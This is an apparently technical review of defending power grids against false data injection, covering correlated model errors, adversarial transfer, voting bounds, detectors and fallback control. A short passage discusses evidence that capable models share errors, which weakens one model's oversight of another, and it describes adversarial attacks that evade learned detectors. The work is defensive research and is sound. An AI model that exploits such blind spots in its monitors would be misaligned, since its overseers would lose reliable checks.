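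Every pair of models predicting Californian house prices had positively correlated errors. The correlations were strongest between methods with similar designs, and some were above 0.7. Networks designed for images made errors on small photographs that correlated only weakly with those of other methods. Correlations were more widespread among language models classifying financial news, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' similar architecture.

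In another of their experiments, which may be more relevant to the grid, they trained eight house-price models, each without one of the inputs. The models that lacked only a minor input, such as the number of rooms, had strongly correlated errors because they all still relied on location and income. Similarly, two load forecasts that depend on the same temperature forecast will probably both be wrong when that forecast is wrong, even if only one of them also uses humidity.

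Li and colleagues also adapted the same pre-trained models to different tasks, and found that base models that did well on one image task usually did well on the others. This is evidence that a base model's quality carries over to the systems built on it, but it doesn't show that two such systems will fail at the same moment.

### Whether better models err more alike

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of whether they share mistakes. Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues (2025) corrected for this with a chance-adjusted measure, which in outline is

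(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree about 65 per cent of the time, nearly always because both were right. If they agree 80 per cent of the time instead, the score is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.4.

Goel and colleagues found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. They argue that this weakens the case for using one model to oversee another. The July 2026 study of generated code found the opposite: stronger models' errors had less in common with those of other models. This may be partly because weak models often made the same simple errors, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, and the strongest models avoided these.

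The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different tasks and measures, but together they exclude a simple rule in either direction. The code study also left out the largest models, and those it used are well behind the best models of late 2026, so an operator choosing models now would have to test the candidates themselves.

### Inputs that mislead several models

The shared errors described so far are accidental. An attacker can also search for a small change to the input that makes a particular model give the wrong answer. The same change often misleads other models, including ones the attacker has never seen, an effect called adversarial transfer.

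Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, show how it works for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. A positive total means one class and a negative total the other. The margin is how far the total lies on the correct side of zero. The most effective change to the input follows the direction of the model's own weights. If the change has size η, and a second model's weights have length 1 and lie at an angle θ to those of the first, the second model's margin falls by

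η cos θ

Suppose both models start with a margin of 0.3 and the attacker makes a change of size 0.5 aimed at the first. Its margin falls to −0.2, so it is wrong. If the second model's weights point 30 degrees away from the first's, its margin falls to −0.13 and it is wrong too. At 60 degrees it keeps a margin of 0.05 and stays right, and at 90 degrees the attack has no effect on it. More complex models don't have a single direction of weights, but Ghanem cites work by Demontis and colleagues showing that the transfer of attacks between them similarly depends on how closely their gradients align. A gradient is the direction in which a change to the input affects the model most.

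Hsu and colleagues show that, for any two classifiers, whatever their architecture, the error rates on a set of attacked inputs can't differ by more than the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. If an attack makes one model wrong 80 per cent of the time and a second model agrees with it on 90 per cent of the attacked inputs, the second is wrong at least 70 per cent of the time.

### The case for voting among dissimilar models

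Hsu and colleagues also prove that a vote can resist such attacks. Take an odd number k of models, and suppose an attack fools each with a probability of at most p, where p is below one half. If the models are fooled independently, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

(2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ

When p is 10 per cent, the upper limit for k models is 0.6ᵏ, which is 22 per cent for three models and 0.4 per cent for eleven. The true figure for three independent models is 2.8 per cent. The limit approaches zero as the number of models grows.

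A second theorem drops the assumption of independence and allows a correlation of up to ρ between any two models' errors. However many models vote, the guaranteed limit then never falls below

p(1 − p)ρ / [p(1 − p)ρ + (½ − p)²]

With p still at 10 per cent, this floor is 2.7 per cent for a correlation of 0.05, 10 per cent for 0.2 and 22 per cent for 0.5. At a correlation of 0.2, the theorem therefore guarantees no better result from a thousand models than from one, although the vote may do better in practice.

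The case for voting and the evidence of transfer involve the same mathematics and differ only on how often an input that fools one model also fools the others. Neither the models' accuracy on normal data nor the number of models establishes that rate.

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (July 2025) gives some experimental evidence. The researchers trained three image networks with different architectures on the same photographs of German traffic signs, then slightly altered the test images to mislead the networks. The table shows the percentage of signs recognised correctly under the stronger of two attack methods, at two sizes of alteration.

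| | No attack | Smaller alteration | Larger alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3 | 46.9 | 41.6 |
| VGG16 | 97.3 | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2 | 55.5 | 51.1 |
| Majority vote | 97.9 | 61.7 | 61.7 |

Under attack, the vote did better than each individual model, though it was still wrong on more than a third of the signs. With the larger alteration, it was right more often than if the models' errors had been independent, which would have given at most 57 per cent. If the vote and the individual models were tested on the same images, the models must have tended to fail on different ones. The paper doesn't specify which model each attack was aimed at, so the result is good evidence that attacks don't always transfer between models, but weak evidence about an attacker who targets all three together.

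On a second set of signs, the majority vote got 91.0 per cent right under the smaller alteration, slightly less than the best single model's 92.1. On the German signs, the vote made 338 dangerous errors under the smaller alteration, such as confusing two speed limits, compared with 118 for EfficientNetB0 alone. One likely reason is that when all three models disagreed, the system used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest model. The weighted vote mentioned in the previous section made only 48 such errors.

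An attacker who knows about the vote can look for a change that fools most of the voting models. Hsu and colleagues argue that this is difficult, because the search takes much more computation and a suitable change may not exist. But diversity can also help attackers. Hsu and colleagues cite research in which attackers used a diverse set of their own models to produce attacks that transferred better.

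### What carries over to the grid

Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, studied such attacks against a neural network trained to recognise stealthy injections on a simulated 118-bus grid. The attacker knew both the grid and the network, and adjusted the false readings until the network classified them as normal. The attacker used only changes that the residual test would also accept, so the same false readings could pass two quite different checks.

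Three standard defences had serious limitations. One trains a second network to recognise manipulated inputs, assuming that they look statistically unusual. This fails on the grid because the manipulated readings still have to obey the physics. The researchers' own defence adds random padding to the input during training and use, so the attacker can't predict exactly what the network will receive. This greatly reduced the attack's success with little loss of accuracy on normal inputs.

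This study tested single detectors rather than a vote, but it suggests that the risk of an attack transferring between grid models depends only on how similarly they respond to the changes an attacker can use. Those changes must fit the power-flow equations, such as raising P13 and P23 together in the three-bus grid. Two models may respond alike to them even if they respond very differently to arbitrary changes.

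The rest of the evidence in this section comes from computer programs, house prices, text and photographs. The mechanisms should carry over to the grid, because grid models also face hard cases, share training data and have gradients, but the numbers probably won't. Real emergencies are rare, so suppliers may all train on the same few records or the same simulator, which could make grid models' errors more alike than those in these experiments. But the grid's physical constraints leave attackers fewer ways to alter the input than they would have with an image.

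### Which differences help

| What differs | Evidence | Likely value |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or programming language | Small effect on voting in the July 2026 code study | Low |
| Minor inputs | House-price errors stayed strongly correlated | Low |
| Architecture | Errors less alike for very different designs, but still related | Moderate |
| Model or supplier | Largest effect in the code study | Moderate, if the models have different origins |
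| Training data and main inputs | Sharing them goes with shared errors | Probably high |
| Objective | Not tested separately in these studies | Uncertain |
| Method, such as a physics calculation instead of a learned model | Doesn't depend on training data | High for the errors it covers |

Two models coming from different suppliers is weak evidence that they are independent. Ghanem points out that suppliers train on overlapping public data and may adapt the same base model. He cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models. At least 62 per cent of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. A utility could ask suppliers which base model, data and simulator they used, and count two products as one vote if the suppliers' answers match.

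Giving models different objectives seems promising, though it has not been tested directly. One model could look for the cheapest dispatch while another looks for reasons a proposed dispatch would break a limit. A shortcut that helps the first model meet its objective would not help the second. But both could still make the same wrong assumption about the grid, and if all the models receive the same false readings, none of these differences will correct them.

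Diversity also makes training data harder to keep confidential. Hsu and colleagues found that an attacker with access to several models could reconstruct more of their training data, particularly if the models were dissimilar. For a utility, those data could include details of the network that help an attacker design a stealthy injection. The utility should therefore avoid publishing the models that vote. Keeping some models in reserve also lets it switch to one that behaves differently if it discovers an attack on those in use.

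### Measuring correlation before relying on a vote

An operator can measure how often models fail together by running them all on the same recorded and simulated cases, with a clear definition of failure, such as an action that would overload a line. For each pair, the operator then divides the number of joint failures by the number expected from the models' separate failure rates, so a ratio of 1 means the two models fail independently.

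Reliably measuring how often models fail together takes many cases, especially when the models are good. If two models each fail 5 per cent of the time, they should both fail by chance in 0.25 per cent of cases. To distinguish twice that rate from chance by three standard deviations, the operator needs enough cases to expect about nine joint failures by chance, which means 3,600 cases. If each model fails only 0.5 per cent of the time, the operator needs 360,000. That many simulated cases may be practical, but no utility has that many real emergencies on record. The test also has to include difficult conditions in realistic proportions, and the operator should report the results for those conditions separately, because voting between models can fail in storms even when the average result is good.

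Ghanem suggests a similar ratio for a model that reviews another's proposals. The operator divides the rate at which the reviewer misses the proposer's errors by the rate at which it misses comparable errors from an unrelated source. In the previous section's example, a reviewer that missed a fifth of the proposer's errors let wrong actions through in 1 per cent of cases. If that fifth came from a test with unrelated errors and the ratio is 3, the reviewer actually misses three fifths of the proposer's errors and lets wrong actions through in 3 per cent of cases.

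Models that rarely fail together on normal data may still be vulnerable to the same manipulation, so attacks need a separate test. In a simulator, the operator's security team can build physically consistent attacks against each model and count how often they fool the others, then repeat the test with attacks designed to fool the whole vote. Disagreement between models on normal data is only a rough substitute for this test. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments on six data sets, models that disagreed more with the attacked model generally resisted the attack better, but the relationship was weaker on two of the sets.

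Any of these results can change when a supplier updates a model. If two suppliers move to the same base model, for example, two fairly independent votes could effectively become one. The operator should therefore repeat the tests after every update, before the new version votes on live actions.

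## Checking models that see different evidence

Using models with different suppliers, training data and methods doesn't help if they all receive the stealthy injection from the three-bus grid. Even models that work perfectly will then agree that bus 3 is drawing 0.5 when it is actually drawing 0.3, and better models will only agree on this wrong answer more reliably.

The models could also look for signs that the readings are false, but the data they receive limit how often any model can succeed.

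### A limit that voting can't raise

Let Z stand for everything a check reads, including any earlier readings or network traffic. Whatever its method, the check divides the possible values of Z into those that raise an alarm and those that don't. Call the alarm values A, and let P and Q be the probabilities of different values of Z in normal operation and under a particular attack. The false-alarm rate is then P(A) and the recall is Q(A), so

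recall − false-alarm rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of values. It is 0 if attacked data look exactly like normal data and 1 if the two never overlap. If the distance is 0.2 and the operator accepts a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, no check on Z can detect more than 25 per cent of these attacks.

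Voting can't raise this limit if every model reads the same Z. The result of the vote then also depends only on Z, so the vote is another check with its own set of alarm values. Voting may still bring several mediocre detectors closer to the limit.

The table shows a simple case in which Z is a single number that normally follows a bell curve, and the attack raises it by a fixed amount. The false-alarm rate is 5 per cent throughout.

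| Shift, in standard deviations | Total variation distance | Upper limit on recall | Recall of the best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 25% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 43% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 92% | 91% |

A likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm when the data are sufficiently more likely under attack than in normal operation. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that this test gives the best trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, but that its error rates are generally hard to calculate. Real detectors usually do worse than this test because nobody knows exactly which attack to expect.

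The first row is the best case for the attacker. *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation* (2020) calls an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can have a recall above its false-alarm rate. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) uses the same definition.

### What the residual test leaves unused

A stealthy injection doesn't change the residual, so the residual test is always in the first row of the table. But the residual is only part of the data, and the false readings may describe a state that the grid is rarely or never in.

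Suppose the load at bus 3 at this time of day averages 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The false load of 0.5 is two standard deviations too high, so a test on the load alone could detect up to 64 per cent of such injections. The readings at bus 2 may be even more revealing, because they show the bus feeding 0.1 into the grid, which is impossible if it has no generator.

An attacker can make a smaller or more plausible change, but it will usually do less harm. *Stealth Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints* (2022) treats this as a weighted trade-off between disrupting the state estimate and keeping the attacked data statistically close to normal data.

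Past readings help because a small shift becomes easier to detect the longer it persists. The best test detects a shift of half a standard deviation only 13 per cent of the time from one reading. If the shift persists for 16 independent readings, their average is two of its own standard deviations from normal, and the test detects the shift 64 per cent of the time. After 36 readings, it does so 91 per cent of the time. *Data-Injection Attacks* (2021) gives the general result that the probability of missing an attack eventually falls exponentially with the number of observations. This probability falls more slowly on a real grid because successive readings aren't independent, since a load that is high now will probably still be high in a minute.

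A check should also read all the meters together. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) distinguishes between detection that uses all the measurements and detection that uses one at a time. An injection can keep each meter within its normal range while producing a combination that never occurs in normal operation, so three models that each read a third of the meters could miss it.

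### Which data reveal which attack

In November 2026, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, compared several kinds of data on a simulated 14-bus grid. Their detector was a random forest, a large group of decision trees that vote. They trained it on three kinds of attack:

- a structural attack, which disturbs the network traffic but leaves the measurements consistent
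- a naive value attack, which changes readings without regard to the grid's structure, so they no longer fit together
- a stealthy injection

The detector received network data, the residuals of all the meters, or both. The researchers set each alarm threshold to give a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent.

| Data | Structural | Naive value | Stealthy injection | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
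| Network data | 100% | 6% | 6% | 5.9% |
| Residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% | 6.2% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% | 6.2% |

Combining the two kinds of data let the detector catch anything detectable from either kind alone. But stealthy injections set off the alarm no more often than normal data did, because they left no trace in either kind.

The network data in this test were simulated, so Hoque and colleagues also tested a detector on recorded IEC 104 traffic. They divided the recordings into 7,107 two-minute windows, of which 637 contained attacks. The detector read the message headers but not the reported values. Its recall was 0.98 for attacks that blocked reports, 0.87 for replayed messages, and between 0.11 and 0.35 for attacks that altered values or impersonated a device. Even a better model could not recover an altered value from the headers alone, because they don't contain the reported values.

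The false-alarm rate was 2.4 per cent, or about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift. The researchers warn that this many would tire operators in a real control room. In more than 90 per cent of the altered-value windows that the detector wrongly passed as normal, its confidence was below 0.7. An operator could send such low-confidence windows for a physical check, which would help if the altered values no longer fitted the grid.

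### Detecting slow changes

Hoque and colleagues tried to catch stealthy injections by examining the sequence of estimated grid states. They first confirmed the problem with a full nonlinear estimator on the 14-bus grid, where an injection shifted one estimated angle by 4 degrees while the average chi-squared statistic stayed at 43.6. They then tried two tests that don't rely on the residual.

The temporal test forecasts the next estimate from the recent level and trend. It keeps a running total of how far the estimates depart from the forecasts:

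Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ)

Here Xₜ is a score for how surprising the latest estimate is, chosen to be negative on average in normal operation. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold. *OT-DETECT* (2026) shows that, for tests of this kind, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but weakens the guarantees on missed attacks and detection delay.

This test catches sudden changes, but its forecasts come from the estimates the attacker is falsifying. If the attacker increases the injection slowly enough, the increase becomes part of the forecast trend.

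The operating-pattern test checks whether the estimated state resembles the grid's normal states, regardless of how fast it changed. In the three-bus grid, if bus 3 is the only load, θ3 is always twice θ2. The true angles of −0.1 and −0.2 fit this pattern, but the injected −0.1 and −0.3 don't, however slowly the attacker introduces them. On larger grids, Hoque and colleagues found the patterns with principal component analysis, which identifies the combinations of values that vary most in normal data. Six patterns were enough for the 27 state variables of the 14-bus grid, and eight for the 235 variables of a 118-bus grid.

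With too few patterns, normal changes in load look suspicious, and with as many patterns as variables, every state fits. Hoque and colleagues chose the number by testing on normal data the model hadn't seen. Keeping enough patterns to explain 99.9 per cent of the variation, a common rule, would have meant using 165 on the 118-bus grid, and the detector would have been badly calibrated.

The next table shows the share of 50 injections that each test detected when the falsified angle grew by a fixed amount at each step.

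| Change per step | Temporal, 14 buses | Pattern, 14 buses | Temporal, 118 buses | Pattern, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.5% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

At the slowest rate on the larger grid, the pattern test detected more than three times as many injections as the temporal test, with fewer false alarms. The two tests together detected 40 per cent of injections, fewer than the pattern test alone. Each extra test uses up part of the permitted false alarms, so adding a weak one can lower the detection rate.

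The 48 per cent figure probably depends on the length of the trials. Each lasted 40 steps, so an injection growing by 0.02 degrees a step could reach at most 0.8 degrees. The pattern test responds to the total change, so it would probably detect more of these injections if they kept growing. An attacker who makes changes slowly can evade the temporal test indefinitely, but must keep the total change small to evade the pattern test. On the 14-bus grid, a shift of about 0.36 degrees exceeded the pattern test's limit in a single snapshot. A shift of that size would still distort the calculated flow on a line with a 5-degree angle difference by about 7 per cent.

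The false-alarm rates here are also per 40-step trial, not per estimate. If the estimator ran once a minute, a rate of 5 per cent would mean nearly two false alarms a day.

An attacker who can change all three flows in the three-bus grid could evade the pattern test by making the angles appear to be −0.15 and −0.3, which fits the pattern perfectly, as if the load at bus 3 were 0.45. This needs access to more meters, and the attacker can't choose a false angle at one bus without also changing others. Hoque and colleagues calculated that on the 14-bus grid, an average of 88 per cent of the squared size of a shift in a single state variable falls outside the normal patterns. They didn't test an attacker who coordinates changes across many buses to stay within the patterns.

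### Attackers who adapt to the detector

A learned detector can find stealthy injections if it uses the measurements instead of the residuals. Hoque and colleagues trained another random forest on 1,200 normal states and 1,200 stealthy injections from the 14-bus grid. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The residual test could not detect the injections, but many of them described unusual states.

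The researchers then simulated an attacker who searched for injections that still obeyed the simplified power-flow equations but that the detector would classify as normal. On a version of the grid with some lines unmetered, the share of injections the detector caught fell to 26 per cent. Retraining the detector on such injections raised that share to 53 per cent but slightly reduced its accuracy on ordinary data.

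Detection scores can also be too high because of how researchers divide their data. Hoque and colleagues showed this with a public set of real network and physical recordings, which they cut into 1,529 half-second windows covering normal operation and five kinds of attack. Researchers usually shuffle the windows before choosing some for testing, which puts almost identical neighbouring windows in both the training and test data.

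| How the test windows were chosen | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.96 |
| Whole blocks of time kept together | 0.93 |
| Trained on the past, tested on the next block, eight times | 0.88 |
| Trained on the first 75%, tested on the last 25% | 0.80 |

All five types of model in the comparison scored between 0.05 and 0.12 lower on the eight time-ordered tests than on shuffled windows. The model that made most use of the order of events had the best shuffled score, 0.99, but its score also fell the most. The best four models differed by only 0.03 on the time-ordered tests, so a buyer would learn more by asking how a supplier tested its detector than by asking which type of model it uses.

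Even the time-ordered scores may be too high. Each kind of attack came from a separate recording session, so the detector could have learned to recognise the session instead of the attack. The false data injections were also crude, with current variations about 11 standard deviations above normal.

Hoque and colleagues did not test network and physical data together on one realistic grid with stealthy injections. Their real recordings did not include the grid's layout, and the traffic for their simulated grids was also simulated. The grid simulations also used artificial loads, included no PMUs, and assumed the same noise level for every type of meter. Real daily and seasonal changes would probably add more normal patterns and make attacks a little easier to hide.

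### Attackers who don't know the grid

Hoque and colleagues found that an attacker with partial knowledge of the grid was the easiest to detect, because the false readings were large and inconsistent with one another. A second study from November 2026, *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues), gives reason to doubt that a utility can protect itself by keeping its network model secret. It simulated an attacker who had only past and present readings from the sensors under their control. The attacker's neural network used these readings to learn approximate relationships between power and voltage, and to produce false readings that looked normal.

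The test grid had 300 buses, 87 of them with sensors, and its demand followed a year of hourly data from PJM, a large American grid operator. The attacker controlled between 10 and 100 per cent of the sensors. Ten learned detectors, all calibrated to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, missed 84 per cent of the attacks on average, even though they had been trained on examples of this attack. The residual test missed 83 per cent.

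The best detector was a graph transformer, a neural network that follows the connections of the grid, with added checks against the power-flow equations. It missed 74 per cent of attacks of this kind but less than 2 per cent of the other seven kinds that Islam and colleagues tried. A utility that tested its detector only on the other seven could easily overestimate its protection.

The gap between a detector's recall and its false-alarm rate is only a lower bound on the total variation distance, so these results don't show that the distance was small, and a better detector might find more. But all ten detectors read the same kind of data, and even the most successful one in each trial missed 73 per cent on average. Adding data the attacker can't change therefore seems more promising than trying another similar model.

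Islam and colleagues point out that unaltered readings from neighbouring sensors can expose an inconsistency. In their experiments, however, the residual test missed 82 per cent of attacks even when the attacker controlled only a tenth of the sensors. One reason may be that the grid had few spare sensors, since the researchers chose the smallest number that put one at or next to every bus. They studied only one test grid and did all the evaluation offline.

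### A detector for small injections

An attacker who learns the grid from records will make small errors, which Li, Xiao and colleagues try to detect in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (June 2026). Their method doesn't need the matrix H. It finds the main ways in which a series of past readings vary together, then measures how much of each new set of readings doesn't fit those patterns.

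Many learning methods prepare the data by rescaling each meter's readings separately, which changes relationships such as P13 = P12 + P23 in the three-bus grid. Li and colleagues instead divide all the readings taken at one moment by the same number, which preserves these relationships, and then subtract the average over the whole series.

The researchers compared the method with four learned detectors on grids of 14 to 118 buses. The injections moved the estimated states by more than 5 per cent with almost no effect on the residual. Two of the learned detectors did about as well as the new method on the smallest grid but were poor at locating the attacks on larger ones. The new method worked with relative measurement noise of up to about 0.01, a level the researchers consider typical of PMUs. When the noise exceeded about 0.08, an attacker could shift the states by 5 per cent without detection.

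Missing meters made less difference on the large grid than on the small one. The F1 score fell by less than 0.2 with up to five meters missing on the 14-bus grid and with more than 130 missing on the 118-bus grid. The method also worked with the full nonlinear equations, although its scores varied more.

According to Li and colleagues' analysis, their method reacts to the part of an injection that no state of the grid could produce. An exact injection, a = Hc, has no such part. If the attacker learns H from noisy records, that part shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so quadrupling the records halves it. The method is therefore probably most useful against an attacker with limited data. An operating-pattern test can still react to an exact injection if the injection describes an unusual state. Islam and colleagues didn't include this method among their ten detectors, so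 its recall against their attack is unknown.

### What counts as independent evidence

A second source of data raises the limit on recall only if it adds information that the attacker hasn't also falsified. In the three-bus grid, the false load of 0.45 fits the normal pattern, but the true load is 0.3, so the error is 0.15. The table shows how often the best test could detect this error with different information about the true load, again with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

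| Information about bus 3 | Typical error | Size of the false change | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual load at this time of day | 0.10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 44% |
| A forecast that uses today's weather | 0.05 | 3 standard deviations | 91% |
| A separate meter | 0.02 | 7.5 standard deviations | Nearly 100% |

A separate meter is by far the best source of independent evidence, provided the attacker can't tamper with it too. Two readings that look independent on a diagram can still pass through the same device, so engineers need to trace each one back to its sensor.

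| Second source | What it can expose | What could falsify both |
|---|---|---|
| Another sensor on the same line, with its own wiring and merging unit | Tampering with one sensor or device | An intruder with access to the whole substation, or a shared clock |
| Another communication link from the same device | Changes made on one link | A compromised device, which sends the same false value over both |
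| A sensor in a neighbouring substation | Falsification confined to one substation | A compromised server that receives both readings |
| A forecast from weather and past demand | A large change in load | False readings in the past data |

Neighbouring substations are particularly useful because they measure the two ends of the same line. The power that enters at one end must leave at the other, apart from small and predictable losses. An attacker would need to falsify the readings at both ends to hide a false flow. The grid's frequency is even easier to check because it is nearly the same everywhere. Grid-Guard's first check relies on this.

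A forecast is independent only if it doesn't learn from the readings it is supposed to check. The temporal test in Hoque and colleagues' study failed on slow injections because it learned from the readings it was checking. A forecast based on weather and last year's demand would not follow a false trend that began this morning, but it can be wrong during a real emergency, when loads and generators behave unusually.

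Forecasts also have to be local. In Islam and colleagues' simulations, the attack misplaced load equal to 22 per cent of total demand, about 4,100 MW, but the errors at different buses largely cancelled out, so total demand was wrong by only about 30 MW on average. A forecast for the whole grid would almost certainly miss the attack. Forecasts for single buses are usually less accurate, so they would expose only larger changes.

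When AI models cross-check each other, at least one should receive readings that travelled by a different route. One model might use SCADA data while another uses PMU data sent over a separate fibre. SCADA readings can be several seconds old, so the models' answers will differ slightly even in normal operation, and the tolerance for disagreement has to allow for that. The operator should also have a check that compares the two sets of readings directly, because a clear contradiction between them may not be visible in the models' recommendations.

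### Placing sensors for detection

Sensors that make the state estimate more accurate aren't necessarily the best for detecting attacks. Elnour and colleagues used a program to place sensors while training a detector. It searched for layouts in which every bus had at least two sensors on it or on directly connected buses, and it gave more weight to important buses.

The benefit of the extra sensors varied widely across the seven test grids simulated. The sensors raised recall by 5 to 7 percentage points on two 30-bus grids and the 118-bus grid, made little difference on the 57-bus and 200-bus grids, and slightly reduced performance on the 14-bus and 39-bus grids. The researchers suggest that the smaller grids already had extensive measurements, and that on the densely connected 200-bus grid the new sensors mostly duplicated information the detector already had. A utility should therefore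 simulate the benefit on its own network before buying sensors for this purpose.

Elnour and colleagues used a physics-informed graph transformer, the type of detector that did best in Islam and colleagues' tests. They reported an average recall of 87 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent, on a kind of attack the detector hadn't seen in training. But those attacks left large mismatches in the power-flow equations, which made them much easier to detect than the learned attack that got past the same type of detector 74 per cent of the time.

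The placement rule requires two sensors near each bus but doesn't require them to use separate communication routes. Two sensors that report through one RTU therefore satisfy it, although whoever controls the RTU can falsify both. A utility concerned about attackers who take over devices could also require the two sensors to use different devices and links.

### Combining network and physical data in the field

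Sandia National Laboratories' *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence* describes a detector that combines network and physical data and runs on cheap single-board computers or existing grid devices. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and reconstruct them. An autoencoder trained only on normal data usually reconstructs unusual data badly, so a large reconstruction error can serve as an alarm. The developers therefore don't need examples of every attack, but they do need a lot of normal data.

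The main difficulty was that voltage, current and frequency readings arrive 60 times a second, whereas network messages arrive irregularly, so the team had to extract the important signals from both before combining them. Combining them can help detect an attacker who alters readings on the network, because the intrusion may cause unusual traffic even if the false values look plausible. But a compromised sensor that sends messages on its normal schedule may not cause any unusual traffic.

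The system works at three levels. Each device looks for abnormalities in its own data, devices on the same network share data and alerts, and different grid operators share only results and alerts. An alert from another operator can be valuable because it comes from sensors and links that a local intruder probably doesn't control. The absence of an alert is much weaker evidence, because the attack may not affect that operator's part of the grid.

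Sandia National Laboratories tested the detector in simulation, then on hardware connected to a simulation, and then at a solar farm in New Mexico. The announcement includes no recall or false-alarm rates. The solar farm should provide realistic traffic, which Hoque and colleagues' simulated grids lacked, but the team would have to stage attacks there to measure recall.

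## What the controller does when a check fails

When a tag fails or several models disagree, the controller can discard the suspect reading, hold the last good value, substitute an estimate, block the proposed action, switch to conventional control or ask an operator. Each option has drawbacks, and there is usually too little time for most of them. A relay needs about 20 milliseconds to recognise a fault, which is too short to consult an operator. Automatic generation control repeats every 2 to 5 seconds, according to *AGC Frequency Control*, and dispatch allows minutes.

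| Task | Time available | Suitable response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Discard the frame and fill a short gap, or block if the gap is long | A real fault may stay on the line |
| Damping oscillations | A fraction of a second | Substitute an estimate, or stop damping | A wrong estimate can make the oscillation worse |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds | Hold the last setpoint, then switch to local control | Generation drifts away from demand |
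| Dispatch | Minutes | Block the AI's proposal and use the conventional program, or ask an operator | A more expensive dispatch, and staff time |

### Gaps in the sampled values

A relay that rejects a frame because of a bad tag is in the same position as one that never received the frame. According to Chase, Jessup and colleagues (2019) in *Protection and Testing Considerations for IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Distance*, a relay missing only a few frames can interpolate and carry on without an alarm. In their test, after losing more than three frames in a row, the relay blocked its distance protection, which uses voltage and current to judge how far away a fault is. The protection stayed blocked for one more cycle after the data returned so that the relay's filters could settle.

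Interpolation works well for short gaps because the current normally follows a smooth wave. At 4,800 samples a second on a 60 Hz grid, successive samples are 4.5 degrees apart. If one is missing, a straight line between its neighbours is wrong by at most 0.3 per cent of the wave's peak, while repeating the last value could be wrong by 7.9 per cent. With three missing in a row, these maximum errors rise to 1.2 and 24 per cent. The relay must wait for the next good sample to interpolate, but even with three missing this takes less than a millisecond.

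Blocking the relay during longer data gaps prevents false trips. Some relays compare the current entering a line with the current leaving it, and the two normally cancel out. If the relay treated missing data from one end as zero, the current at the other end would look like a fault. Chase and colleagues say such a relay must block itself and tell the relay at the far end to block.

Blocking the relay slows its response to real faults. Chase and colleagues removed 40 frames in a row, about 8 milliseconds of data, while a fault was on the line. With the extra cycle of blocking, the relay couldn't trip for about 25 milliseconds, longer than the 20.5 milliseconds it took on average to trip when no data were missing. Repeated short gaps could keep a relay blocked for much longer than the data are missing, so a utility should count these blocks and investigate if they become frequent.

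### Discarding, holding and replacing slower readings

A state estimator can often work without one reading. In the three-bus grid from earlier, if P13 fails its tag check, the other two flows still determine both angles, and the estimator can calculate that P13 should be 0.2. But it then has no spare measurement, so the residual test can't detect a false P12 or P23. An attacker who can make tags fail might do so to remove the spare readings, so operators should treat a group of failed tags as more serious than the same number of broken meters.

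A common first response for setpoints is to hold the last good value. AEMO's *Automatic Generation Control, SCADA Dispatch Instructions, and Fast Start Facility Operational Behaviour* (2024) gives the rules for power plants in Western Australia. If a plant loses contact with the market operator, it normally keeps following the last setpoint for 10 seconds, then switches to local control. If the market operator takes the plant off automatic control, for example because the control system has failed, the plant does so for 40 seconds before switching. These delays stop a plant from switching back and forth during brief interruptions. The plant's owner normally needs the control room's approval before returning to automatic control.

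Holding the last setpoint does little harm for such short periods. A plant that should be raising its output by 6 MW a minute falls 1 MW behind in 10 seconds and 4 MW behind in 40. AEMO wrote the rules for lost communication, but they would also suit failed authentication if only messages with valid tags restarted the timer. Otherwise, a stream of false messages could keep the plant on an old setpoint indefinitely.

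A controller that damps oscillations can't keep using an old reading for long because the reading should be changing. *Artificial Intelligence based Approach for Identification and Mitigation of Cyber-Attacks* (2024) replaces suspect data with predictions from a neural network. In a simulation without this protection, a random error of 12 per cent in the data shared between generators turned a fading oscillation into a growing one. The predictions kept the controller working during an attack.

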